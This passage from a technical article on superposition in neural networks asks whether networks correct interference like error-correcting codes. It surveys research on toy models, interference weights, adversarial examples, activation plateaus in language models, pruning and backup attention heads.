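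The shapes follow from the ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero. Negative interference therefore adds no error when only one feature is active, so training on very sparse features favours negative overlaps. A negative bias can remove interference from the remaining positive overlaps, but it also distorts weak features. In a regular pentagon, the overlap between neighbouring directions is 0.31, so an active feature with value 1 gives both neighbours an output of 0.31. Lengthening all the directions from 1 to 1.2 and setting the biases to −0.45 brings the neighbours' outputs down to zero and keeps the active feature's output at 1. But a feature with a true value of 0.5 then has an output of 0.28, and any feature weaker than 0.31 has an output of zero. The trained pentagons had only a slight negative bias, which suppresses some of the interference and distorts weak features less.

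The network mostly avoids the need for error correction by placing its errors where the ReLU will discard them. The ReLU corrects errors in a narrow sense when it resets inactive features to zero, but it can't distinguish interference from a weak signal.

One of the 2022 experiments came closer to active correction. The researchers trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature with fewer neurons than separate circuits would need. Shi and colleagues describe how one neuron could excite an output unrelated to the active feature, while a second neuron inhibited that output and the final ReLU removed what was left. One part of the network cancels another part's error, but the weights are set for that particular error and would not help against an unexpected one.

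### Words that occur together

Most of these experiments used independent features, but the features of real text are related. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the training set contained about 1.6 million blocks.

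Interference between correlated features can help. Suppose that two words always occur together and are both represented by the same vector, which has length 0.71 and so an inner product of 0.5 with itself. When the pair occurs, each word's reading gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from the other, so both read 1. The pair takes one dimension instead of two, and the squared lengths of the two words' vectors add up to 1 instead of 2. The arrangement fails if one word occurs alone, because both then read 0.5.

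The shorter lengths matter because many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering interference from d features with a ReLU generally requires directions whose squared lengths add up to about d, whereas exploiting correlations in m dimensions requires a total of only m. Accordingly, Prieto and colleagues saw more of this constructive interference in networks with weight decay or very few dimensions. In an artificial test, they gave 12 features cyclic correlations, like those between the months. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, while those with six to ten arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter interference.

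In the Wikipedia data, January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the network placed the twelve months in a circle. A decoder without a ReLU could recover 98 percent of the variance of the month features, even though no two of them were perpendicular. "Christmas" lay near December, so December's interference strengthened the reading of "Christmas" when both words occurred. When all the months occurred together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

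The word "Beatles" shows both mechanisms. When it was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing of it. In real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames could add to its reading, the network recovered more than half of its variance. Context improved the reading in 81 percent of the test passages that contained the word. In similar passages without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. Related words therefore strengthen the reading of "Beatles" only when the word is present, whereas a hologram can produce a portrait from a signature.

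Both analogies treat overlap between items as a source of errors, such as crosstalk between pictures or confusion between codewords. Constructive interference uses overlap, and it works only because the items are related. It is more like using the rest of a sentence to read a smudged word. The redundancy is already in the text, so the network doesn't have to add any.

The evidence does not show that interference is generally helpful. A word network with 800 dimensions could recover half of the variance for 522 of the most frequent words without a nonlinear step, but it needed one for 4,073 others. Prieto and colleagues point out that a circle is not proof of constructive interference. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face form circles even when their inputs are uncorrelated, because they represent the sine and cosine of an angle. The word network was also much simpler than a language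 model, since it only had to reproduce its input.

### Interference in the weights

When features overlap, the connections between them do too. In a transformer, one matrix writes features into the residual stream and a later layer uses another to read them. Multiplying the two matrices gives a virtual weight for every pair of features, which measures how strongly the first feature acts on the second. Some of these weights exist only because the features' directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two ways to define such interference weights. One is the difference between a network's virtual weights and those it would have if it had room for every feature. The other, which is easier to measure, counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it does not raise the loss.

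Olah and colleagues returned to the 2022 toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2 percent of the time. The useful weights in this model connect each feature to itself. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same useful weights, but its interference weights were unrelated to those of the first. In this setting, chance apparently determines which features interfere with each other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and connections between different features, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them like experiments shown at a lab meeting.

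Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. For each virtual weight, they estimated its effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the predicted probabilities. For samples of weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed and is negative for harmful weights.

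For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the final token "E" follows "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but the effect is usually small because the weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

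The model still predicts the correct token, "E", because it adds the scores from three paths: a direct path from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the layer's neurons. Each path gives its highest score to a wrong token, and the neurons' top-scoring token would turn the word into ACETYLCHOLINATION. These wrong scores stay in the sum, but "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly. This resembles the majority vote of a repetition code, except that the paths carry different evidence rather than copies of one message.

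Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but in each family of weights the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70 percent of all virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 1 percent. Removing 85 percent lowered it by about 7 percent. These results do not show that the transformer could lose 70 percent of its own parameters, because a virtual weight is a product of the transformer's matrices and cannot be removed without changing others. The researchers also chose which weights to remove, whereas damage would be random.

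About 48 percent of the sampled weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse, readable network, but even 30 percent of the virtual weights is about 100 million, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way of identifying interference.

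### The compressed-computation dispute

The autoencoder experiments concern storage. It has been harder to establish whether training also produces computation in superposition, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. If each neuron served only one feature, the network could compute 50 of these functions perfectly but would have to ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network would, which they took as evidence that it computed more than 50 functions.

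Bhagat and colleagues found another explanation. The network received its features along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a residual connection carried the input past the neurons to the output. According to Shi and colleagues, the two together changed the task from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each feature into the others' targets. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage vanished, even in a network first trained with it. Their curves came from single runs without error bars, and they did not fully explain how the network used the mixing. But the original comparison no longer showed computation in superposition.

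Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the mean squared error to the mean fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more. Suppose that ignoring half the features gives an error of 1 on those and 0 on the rest, while sharing neurons gives an error of 0.8 on all of them. Ignoring half the features gives the lower mean squared error (0.5 versus 0.64), but sharing neurons gives the lower mean fourth power (0.41 versus 0.5).

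Training with the squared loss produced a network that computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8, training produced a network that computed all 100 about equally well.

In the fourth-power network, each feature strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which the paper calls its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's weight is about 0.34 to neurons in its codeword and −0.02 to the others. To test whether codewords identify the features, the researchers moved the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the highest output.

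They also built networks from lists of codewords and just three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons and one that scales the output. The output weights came from the pseudoinverse of the input weights, a standard way to undo a linear map as nearly as possible. The losses compare as follows:

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
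| Trained network | 1 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed five-neuron codewords with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Random five-neuron codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 functions computed, 50 ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

Small overlaps between codewords improve the result, as a large minimum distance does in a code, but the exact choice of codewords hardly matters. Unlike a code's decoder, the network does not restore valid patterns. It returns an active feature at about 81 percent of full strength. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the shrinkage as a compromise, since scaling down all outputs also scales down the interference in inactive features. They call the match with the random codes of Hänni and colleagues "suggestive rather than exact". Their network has a single layer and computes with continuous values, and they leave open whether anything like a correction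 layer would appear in a deeper one.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. Under the squared loss, the average squared interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, while under the fourth-power loss it was within 0.02 percent of the minimum. Random codes also came within 0.05 percent, so being close to the minimum does not show that a network learned a clever code. The trained networks did guarantee correct readings for more simultaneously active features than random codes could, though this advantage shrank from 42 percent in the narrowest networks to 18 percent in the widest.

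The same paper measured 40 published weight matrices from larger models, many of them produced by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions. All 40 had more interference than random codes of the same shape, by up to about 20 percent. Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights came within 0.7 percent of the minimum, so the excess seems to reflect what the trained models had learned. Placing related features close together could produce it, but so could anything else that gives some features more room than others.

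### Memorizing eight names

A small memorization task allows a direct comparison between a hand-designed network and a trained one. The network receives a first name and a last name and must decide whether together they name one of eight famous athletes. The hand-designed version has six neurons. Each is assigned four athletes and fires only if the input contains both a first name and a last name from its group. Every athlete has a different set of three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates all three of his, while the invalid "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share. The network subtracts 2.5 from the number of active neurons and accepts the name if the result is positive. Twelve such neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

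The athletes share neurons, but the design does not protect against the loss of one. If a neuron fails, each of the four athletes that use it activates only two neurons, so the network rejects those four names while the other four still work perfectly. Damage to this network therefore deletes particular items, which does not happen with a hologram.

When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, it only partly used this method. A couple of its neurons added evidence that a name was valid. Others worked in pairs and used a simpler test to add evidence that a name was invalid. For example, if "Babe" is worth +1, "Ruth" −1, "Peyton" +2 and "Manning" −2, a valid name adds up to zero, but "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron in each pair detects positive sums and the other negative ones.

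Two neurons of this kind can memorize any number of names, provided that no first or last name occurs twice. The network needs only one number, the mismatch, and never represents who the athlete is, so this method does not require superposition. It also lacks redundancy. If the values for 1,000 names were spread evenly between −1 and 1, they would be about 0.002 apart, and an error of that size could make an invalid name look valid. In a trained two-neuron network, randomly changing each weight by about 10 percent reduced accuracy. Further training on the correct answers restored it, but this is relearning rather than error correction by the network.

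### Errors that an attacker chooses

Superposition is one explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer. The parts of random noise or ordinary interference partly cancel, but an attacker can choose a change whose parts all add up.

In the earlier example, 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a reading above 0.5 counts as active. An attacker can switch on one feature without changing it directly, by changing each of the other features in proportion to its overlap with the target. If the typical change to each feature is 0.002, the whole change has a length of 0.2 and moves the target's reading by about 0.63, enough to cross the threshold. A random change of the same length moves the reading by only about 0.006.

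Spreading a feature over many dimensions therefore protects it from random noise but not from a change aimed along the interfering directions. The Hamming code, by contrast, corrects a single flipped bit even if an attacker chose which bit to flip.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their toy models with input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss. This worked poorly for very sparse features because the ReLUs were usually at zero, which left no slope to follow. The networks were still vulnerable, however, and the researchers could calculate the best attacks directly from the weights.

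Larger networks may have the same weakness in their final layer. Stevinson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), point out that the image classifier ResNet-18 reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, so the directions for the classes must overlap. For a simple linear classifier, the most damaging change to the input follows the difference between the directions of the right and the wrong class. If these two directions overlap with those of unrelated classes, the change also contains traces of those classes.

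Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data, attacks found by gradient descent closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks on one network also worked on another if the two had arranged their features similarly, and the success rate rose from 5 to 98 percent as correlations in the data forced the arrangements to agree. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the networks had as many dimensions as classes, but this test removed the overlap by adding dimensions, so it also changed the network's size. In image transformers, attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output, but this evidence is only a correlation.

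*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the broader claim that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. In its toy models, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis could not count the features in ResNet-18, so they used a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. As they expected, the error was lower for more robust networks, but activations can be easier to reconstruct for reasons other than less superposition.

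Bereska and colleagues got a different result with a different measure, estimating the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over a sparse autoencoder's outputs. They found that as adversarial training made networks more robust, this number rose on simple tasks in networks with capacity to spare, but fell on harder tasks or in networks with less capacity. Elhage and colleagues also acknowledge that there are well-supported explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. The controlled experiments show that overlapping features can make a network vulnerable, but it is still unclear how much they contribute to the vulnerability of ordinary networks.

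## Disturbing language models: is noise corrected?

If a network removes small errors as it computes, adding a small error to its activations should barely affect later computation, but an error too large to remove should affect it strongly. Researchers can test this in a language model without knowing its features. They change one token's residual-stream vector by increasing amounts, run the remaining layers, and compare the later activations or the predictions with those from an undisturbed run.

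In language models, a normal activation vector is surrounded by a region, called an activation plateau, where changes have almost no effect on later layers. It is less clear why plateaus exist or whether they are related to superposition.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) describes the experiment on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The input was a ten-token passage of web text, and the disturbance changed the last token's vector before the second layer. One version rotated the vector towards a random direction without changing its length, so the angle measures the size of the disturbance. At 40 degrees, the component along the original direction falls to 77 percent of the vector's length, and the vector gains a perpendicular component equal to 64 percent of its length.

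Up to about this angle, the predicted probabilities for the next token barely changed. But with artificial starting vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. GPT-2 is therefore insensitive to noise only near the activations it produces itself.

Sparsity could explain this. Suppose a vector is the sum of 100 features, each of strength 1, with nearly perpendicular directions. Rotating the vector by 40 degrees in a random direction changes the reading of a typical inactive feature by about 0.23, but rotating it by the same angle towards that feature's direction changes the reading by 6.4. If the model filters out weak readings, as a ReLU with a negative bias does, random noise should have little effect and a push towards a single feature should have a large one.

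The 2024 experiments also seemed to confirm the prediction about features. A push towards another real activation, used as a stand-in for a feature direction, left the plateau sooner than a push towards an artificial one. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in this comparison. The direction from one activation to another includes the negative of the starting activation, so moving along it also erases the starting activation. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and artificial activations gave almost the same results. Directions from sparse autoencoders always had more effect than uniformly random ones, but whether they had more effect than the improved control depended on the autoencoder. The evidence for plateaus does not depend on the result about directions, but Heimersheim later added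 a note to the 2024 report saying that he was less confident in that result.

### Boundaries between plateaus

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied what lies between two plateaus by moving the last token's vector in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" replacing "very", the output stayed close to that of one prompt or the other along most of the path, with a sudden jump in between. For two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They concluded that similar prompts probably share a region. These examples came from a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, and the contrast was weaker in larger models of the same family.

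Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models the output changed almost in proportion to the distance moved, so plateaus come from training and not automatically from the architecture. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although plateaus did appear in Gemma-2-9B in later experiments.

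*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that plateaus also build up gradually from layer to layer. Each transformer layer has an attention block and an MLP block, which is a small network of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers moved a vector from one prompt's value to another's while holding the output of one type of block constant. Holding the attention outputs constant had little effect, but holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated the plateaus. The plateaus persisted in a version of the model without layer normalization, which rescales the vectors.

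This fits the hand-built designs, in which neurons remove a little interference after each step. But the MLP blocks do most of the nonlinear processing of individual tokens, so they would be a likely source of plateaus under almost any explanation.

The response is flat for small disturbances and then rises steeply, as expected if the network corrects slight damage. However, a good language model also has to make similar predictions for slightly different contexts, which produce slightly different activations. Training could therefore make the output insensitive to small changes in normal activations even in a network without superposition. A better test would look for an effect expected from error correction but not obviously from general robustness.

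### Features against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim proposed such a test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). A network that computes in superposition has to suppress interference, which is usually spread over many features, while preserving a signal that arrives along a single feature. It should therefore respond more strongly to disturbances along feature directions than to those along other directions, a property they call feature-specific error correction.

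The test compares a feature direction with a mixture of two feature directions. If the two are perpendicular, a push along their equal mixture moves each feature only 71 percent as far as a push of the same size along that feature alone. If each feature has its own threshold, a push along the mixture has to be larger before either feature crosses its threshold.

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. The researchers rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short passages of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that the less responsive direction could produce.

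Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions. A mixing angle φ runs from 0 degrees, for the first direction alone, to 90 degrees, for the second. If α is the plateau-breaking angle of the mixture, the researchers look for the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

This equation describes a superellipse. With the two axes scaled to equal length, it is a circle for p = 2 and bulges towards a square as p grows. Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees. An equal mixture then breaks it at 20 degrees if p is 2 and at 21.3 degrees if p is 2.42. As p approaches infinity, the angle approaches 28.9 degrees, and the two features have completely independent thresholds in this limit.

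Some directions have more effect than others. Scaling by α₁ and α₂ removes those differences, so the exponent measures only how a mixture compares with the individual directions in it. In one example, with a direction for wealth and another for gender, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points lay within about 1.2 percent of the curve on average.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

The superellipse is the two-feature case of a more general model. In this model, the response to a disturbance v depends on the sum of wᵢ|fᵢ·v|ᵖ over all features, where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The earlier example of 10,000 features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions shows what the exponent does. If all the weights are 1 and the disturbance has length 1, the sums are:

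| Direction of the disturbance | Sum for p = 2 | Sum for p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | about 11 | about 1.03 |
| Equal mixture of two features | about 11 | about 0.53 |
| Random | about 10 | about 0.03 |

The pure direction and the mixture get the same response when p = 2, but when p = 4 the pure direction gets almost twice the response of the mixture and more than 30 times that of a random direction. This is because a high power gives little weight to small overlaps, even when there are many of them.

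Changing the weights cannot solve the problem for p = 2, because the sum can then be written as vᵀAv, where A is a symmetric matrix with one row per dimension. A has only as many perpendicular principal directions as there are dimensions, and its response in any other direction is a weighted average of its responses along these. It therefore cannot make 10,000 separate directions stand out in 1,000 dimensions. In the example of three arrows at 120 degrees, the squared overlaps of any length-1 vector with the arrows add up to 1.5, so the sum does not distinguish the arrows from the directions between them. If the weights are unequal, a mixture of two sensitive features can get a stronger response than the least sensitive feature.

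An exponent above 2 removes this limit but does not prove superposition. A network with a separate neuron and threshold for each feature could also respond more to pure directions than to mixtures. The experiment examined pairs from a few dozen directions at a time, so it did not count how many directions the model treats specially.

The fit also assumes that features outside the pair contribute little. In the example, they add only 0.03 to the fourth-power sum. At a power of 2.42, they would add about 2.8, which is more than the pair adds. The fitted exponent would then be only about 2.1. So a fitted value may understate the exponent in the general model.

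### The measured exponents

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of candidates:

- Contrastive directions are differences between the average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 of them, covering 14 concepts such as tense and sentiment, ten natural languages and nine programming languages.
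- Sparse-autoencoder directions came from an autoencoder trained on the activations of the same layer. The researchers took the 33 that were most active on a sample of web text.
- MELBO directions get their name from Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. A search procedure finds them by looking for directions that change a later layer's activations as much as possible, without labelled prompts.

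The researchers also used three controls. One was principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and another was uniformly random directions. The most demanding was random differences, built like contrastive directions but from randomly paired passages with no concept in common.

The superellipse formula gives the last column of this table, which is how much further an equal mixture has to move than a pure direction, measured by the sine of the angle.

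| Directions | Mean exponent | 95 percent interval | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

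The intervals for contrastive and sparse-autoencoder directions lie entirely above those of the controls. The MELBO interval overlaps all three control intervals, so the evidence for MELBO directions is weaker. The effect is modest even for contrastive directions. If the thresholds were completely independent, an equal mixture would have to go 41 percent further.

The researchers also found the contrastive result in five models besides Gemma-2-9B: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the text and the way they measured the response. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

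The sparse-autoencoder result covers only Gemma-2-9B. It can be reconciled with an earlier research update, *Finding features in transformers*, in which contrastive directions broke the plateau much sooner than random ones in three models, while sparse-autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. The update measured how soon a direction breaks the plateau, whereas the exponent compares a direction with its mixtures. A direction can need a large push and still need a smaller one than its mixtures do. The update's main test also used the autoencoder directions most active on the particular input, while the later study used those most active across a large sample. Together, the two results give less reason to treat autoencoder directions as the model's own features than the exponent of 2.28 does by itself.

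### A check with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the method detects error correction where it is known to exist by applying it to a small denoising network from Vaintrob (2026), in *A tale of three theories*. The network receives a list of features, two of which are on, with random noise added to every value, and has to return the clean list. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. With 8,192 features, each feature connects to about 100 neurons with random signs, much as in the hand-built correction layer. The connections stay fixed, and the researchers tune only two numbers that scale the input and the output.

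Each neuron applies the function tanh³, which shrinks small inputs to almost zero and levels off for large ones. An input of 0.1 gives 0.001, while an input of 2 gives 0.90. This step removes most scattered noise but keeps readings that agree across a feature's neurons.

The true feature directions in this network had exponents between 3 and 3.4. In one test with 8,192 features, pushes along two feature directions broke the plateau at sizes of about 4.1 and 4.3. An equal mixture of the two broke it at 4.7, and random directions broke it at 5.9. Rotating the directions away from the true features again reduced the exponent towards 2. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, it had already fallen to between 2.3 and 2.6.

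These last values are close to those for contrastive directions in language models. The researchers therefore suggest that language models' true features could have a much higher exponent, and that contrastive directions match those features only approximately. This is plausible, but the toy network has only two layers, on-or-off features and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on its exact values. The test shows that the method can detect error correction, but not that networks without it always have an exponent of 2.

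### Rival explanations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations for plateaus. One is learned robustness. Training may create broad basins of attraction, where later layers pull nearby activations together, whether or not the model corrects interference between features. This would explain why a model benefits from plateaus, but not which computation flattens the response. Even if this explanation is correct, the exponents are still informative because the model responds differently to contrastive directions than to their mixtures.

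The other explanation, a geometric one, is that normal activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and later layers may return slightly displaced activations to that surface. This would also correct errors, but the network would not need to treat any fixed set of feature directions specially. The researchers consider this broadly consistent with their observations, so the exponents do not rule it out.

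Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by adding up sparse-autoencoder directions. Real activations had flatter plateaus than any artificial ones. A more structured kind of sum did no better than random activations, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounted for little of the difference. This counts against the idea that valid activation patterns are simply sparse sums of a dictionary's features. Either this dictionary contains the wrong features, or the model also depends on which features occur together and how strongly.

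Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied the basins in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an activation vector around a circle and measured how much the following layers stretch each part of it. Real activations lie in regions that the layers stretch relatively little, and a ridge of strong stretching separates one real activation from another. Two artificial activations with similar statistics usually share a basin, with no ridge between them. This difference distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with high accuracy in every model.

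Finlayson and colleagues also found signs that models move unusual activations back towards normal ones. Real activation vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones often shrink. The growth rate of artificial vectors approached the normal rate as they passed through more layers. But growth rate is only an indirect measure of correction. An activation can also return to the normal range without returning to its correct value, much as a Hamming decoder outputs the wrong codeword when two bits have flipped.

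Their steering experiments give more direct evidence that basins matter. In a Llama model, moving the first token of a response into a refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. In another test, they pushed activations from English text towards Chinese, adjusting each push so that it ended in the nearby basin. On text from a new source, 6.6 percent of the predicted tokens were clearly not Chinese, compared with 8.2 percent when every push had the same, carefully tuned strength. The basins therefore help predict what a push will do, though the improvement is small.

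These basins may also explain part of the high exponents. The contrastive directions include refusal and ten languages, so a push along one of them may break the plateau by crossing into a neighbouring basin. The direction would then be special even if no mechanism corrects interference feature by feature. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether the exponent is as high for features that vary within a single basin.

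### Suppression without a codebook

The exponents support a limited comparison with error-correcting codes. Unlike holograms, language models suppress small disturbances and suppress mixtures of candidate features slightly more than the candidates themselves.

A decoder also needs a list of valid patterns, and the exponent does not provide one. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents, hoping to discover features without labelled prompts. They found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

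The plateau-breaking angle is also not a count of correctable errors, unlike the Hamming code's limit of one flipped bit. It depends on the direction of the push, comes from the median over 30 passages, and marks the point where the response has already reached half of a large value. A smaller push may already have changed the prediction for some passages.

The experiments also add noise from outside, usually at one token and one layer, and leave every part of the network working. The theory of computation in superposition is about interference that the network itself produces, which need not be random. To show that a model corrects this interference as a decoder would, researchers would have to identify the interference in an activation and then check that later layers remove it and keep the rest.

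## Removing parts of language models: what survives

Half a hologram still shows the whole scene, with more noise and less sharpness. The nearest equivalent for a language model is ablation, in which an experimenter runs the model with a component removed, or with the component's output replaced by zeros or by its output on other text. Ablation would weaken all the model's abilities together if the model stored its features like a sum of random vectors, but it would eliminate some abilities and leave others unaffected if each ability had its own components.

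### Pruning

Engineers prune language models, removing parts of them to make them cheaper to run. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that engineers can remove 30 to 50 percent of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining it. Beyond a threshold, performance collapses quickly.

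Pruning the smallest half of a model's weights does much less damage than cutting a holographic plate in half, because the smallest weights contribute the least. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, the smaller half account for only about 7 percent of the total squared weight, while a random half would account for 50 percent.

Whole layers can also be removed. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, cite a finding by Lad and colleagues that deleting or swapping middle layers preserves 72 to 95 percent of a model's predictions. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers and briefly retrained the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test held up until between a fifth and about half of the layers were removed, depending on the model family, and then fell to chance. Over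 the same range, the error in predicting the next word rose slowly and steadily.

The shape of the damage curve depends on what one measures. Suppose that the right answer scores 0.95 points above its nearest rival and that removing each layer reduces that lead by 0.1. The model still answers correctly until the tenth layer is removed. A steady decline in the lead can thus produce a sudden drop in accuracy that resembles the failure of an error-correcting code.

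Average scores also don't show which items a model has lost, and compressing a model spreads the loss less evenly than cutting a hologram does. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which compression disproportionately harmed rare examples, factual knowledge and less common languages. Duan recently rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to seven-bit numbers. The model's next-word predictions improved slightly on average, but the rounding degraded 18.7 percent of the active features that a sparse autoencoder had found.

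### Backup heads

A model that still works after losing a component may not have been using it, or may have another component that can do the same job. Removing components together distinguishes the two cases. Removing two unused components does no harm, but removing two that can replace each other does a lot, even though removing either one alone does little.

The best-known example is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a few attention heads, the units in an attention layer that copy information between tokens. Three "name mover" heads help copy the right name to the output.

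In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 logits higher than the wrong one (logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the backups are more than unused capacity.

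To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage, the ranking placed the known backups higher only 40 percent of the time, no better than chance, so these heads respond to the loss of particular components and not to damage in general.

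This makes a backup head more like a spare part than a piece of a hologram. Each piece of a diffuse hologram already contains the scene and keeps doing what it did before the cut, whereas a backup head changes what it does. A backup head also differs from a parity check because it doesn't help reconstruct the name movers' lost output from what remains of it. It can copy "Mary" from the prompt, where the name still appears. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that these heads sometimes also move names in ordinary text, so they are spare only for this task.

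### The Hydra effect

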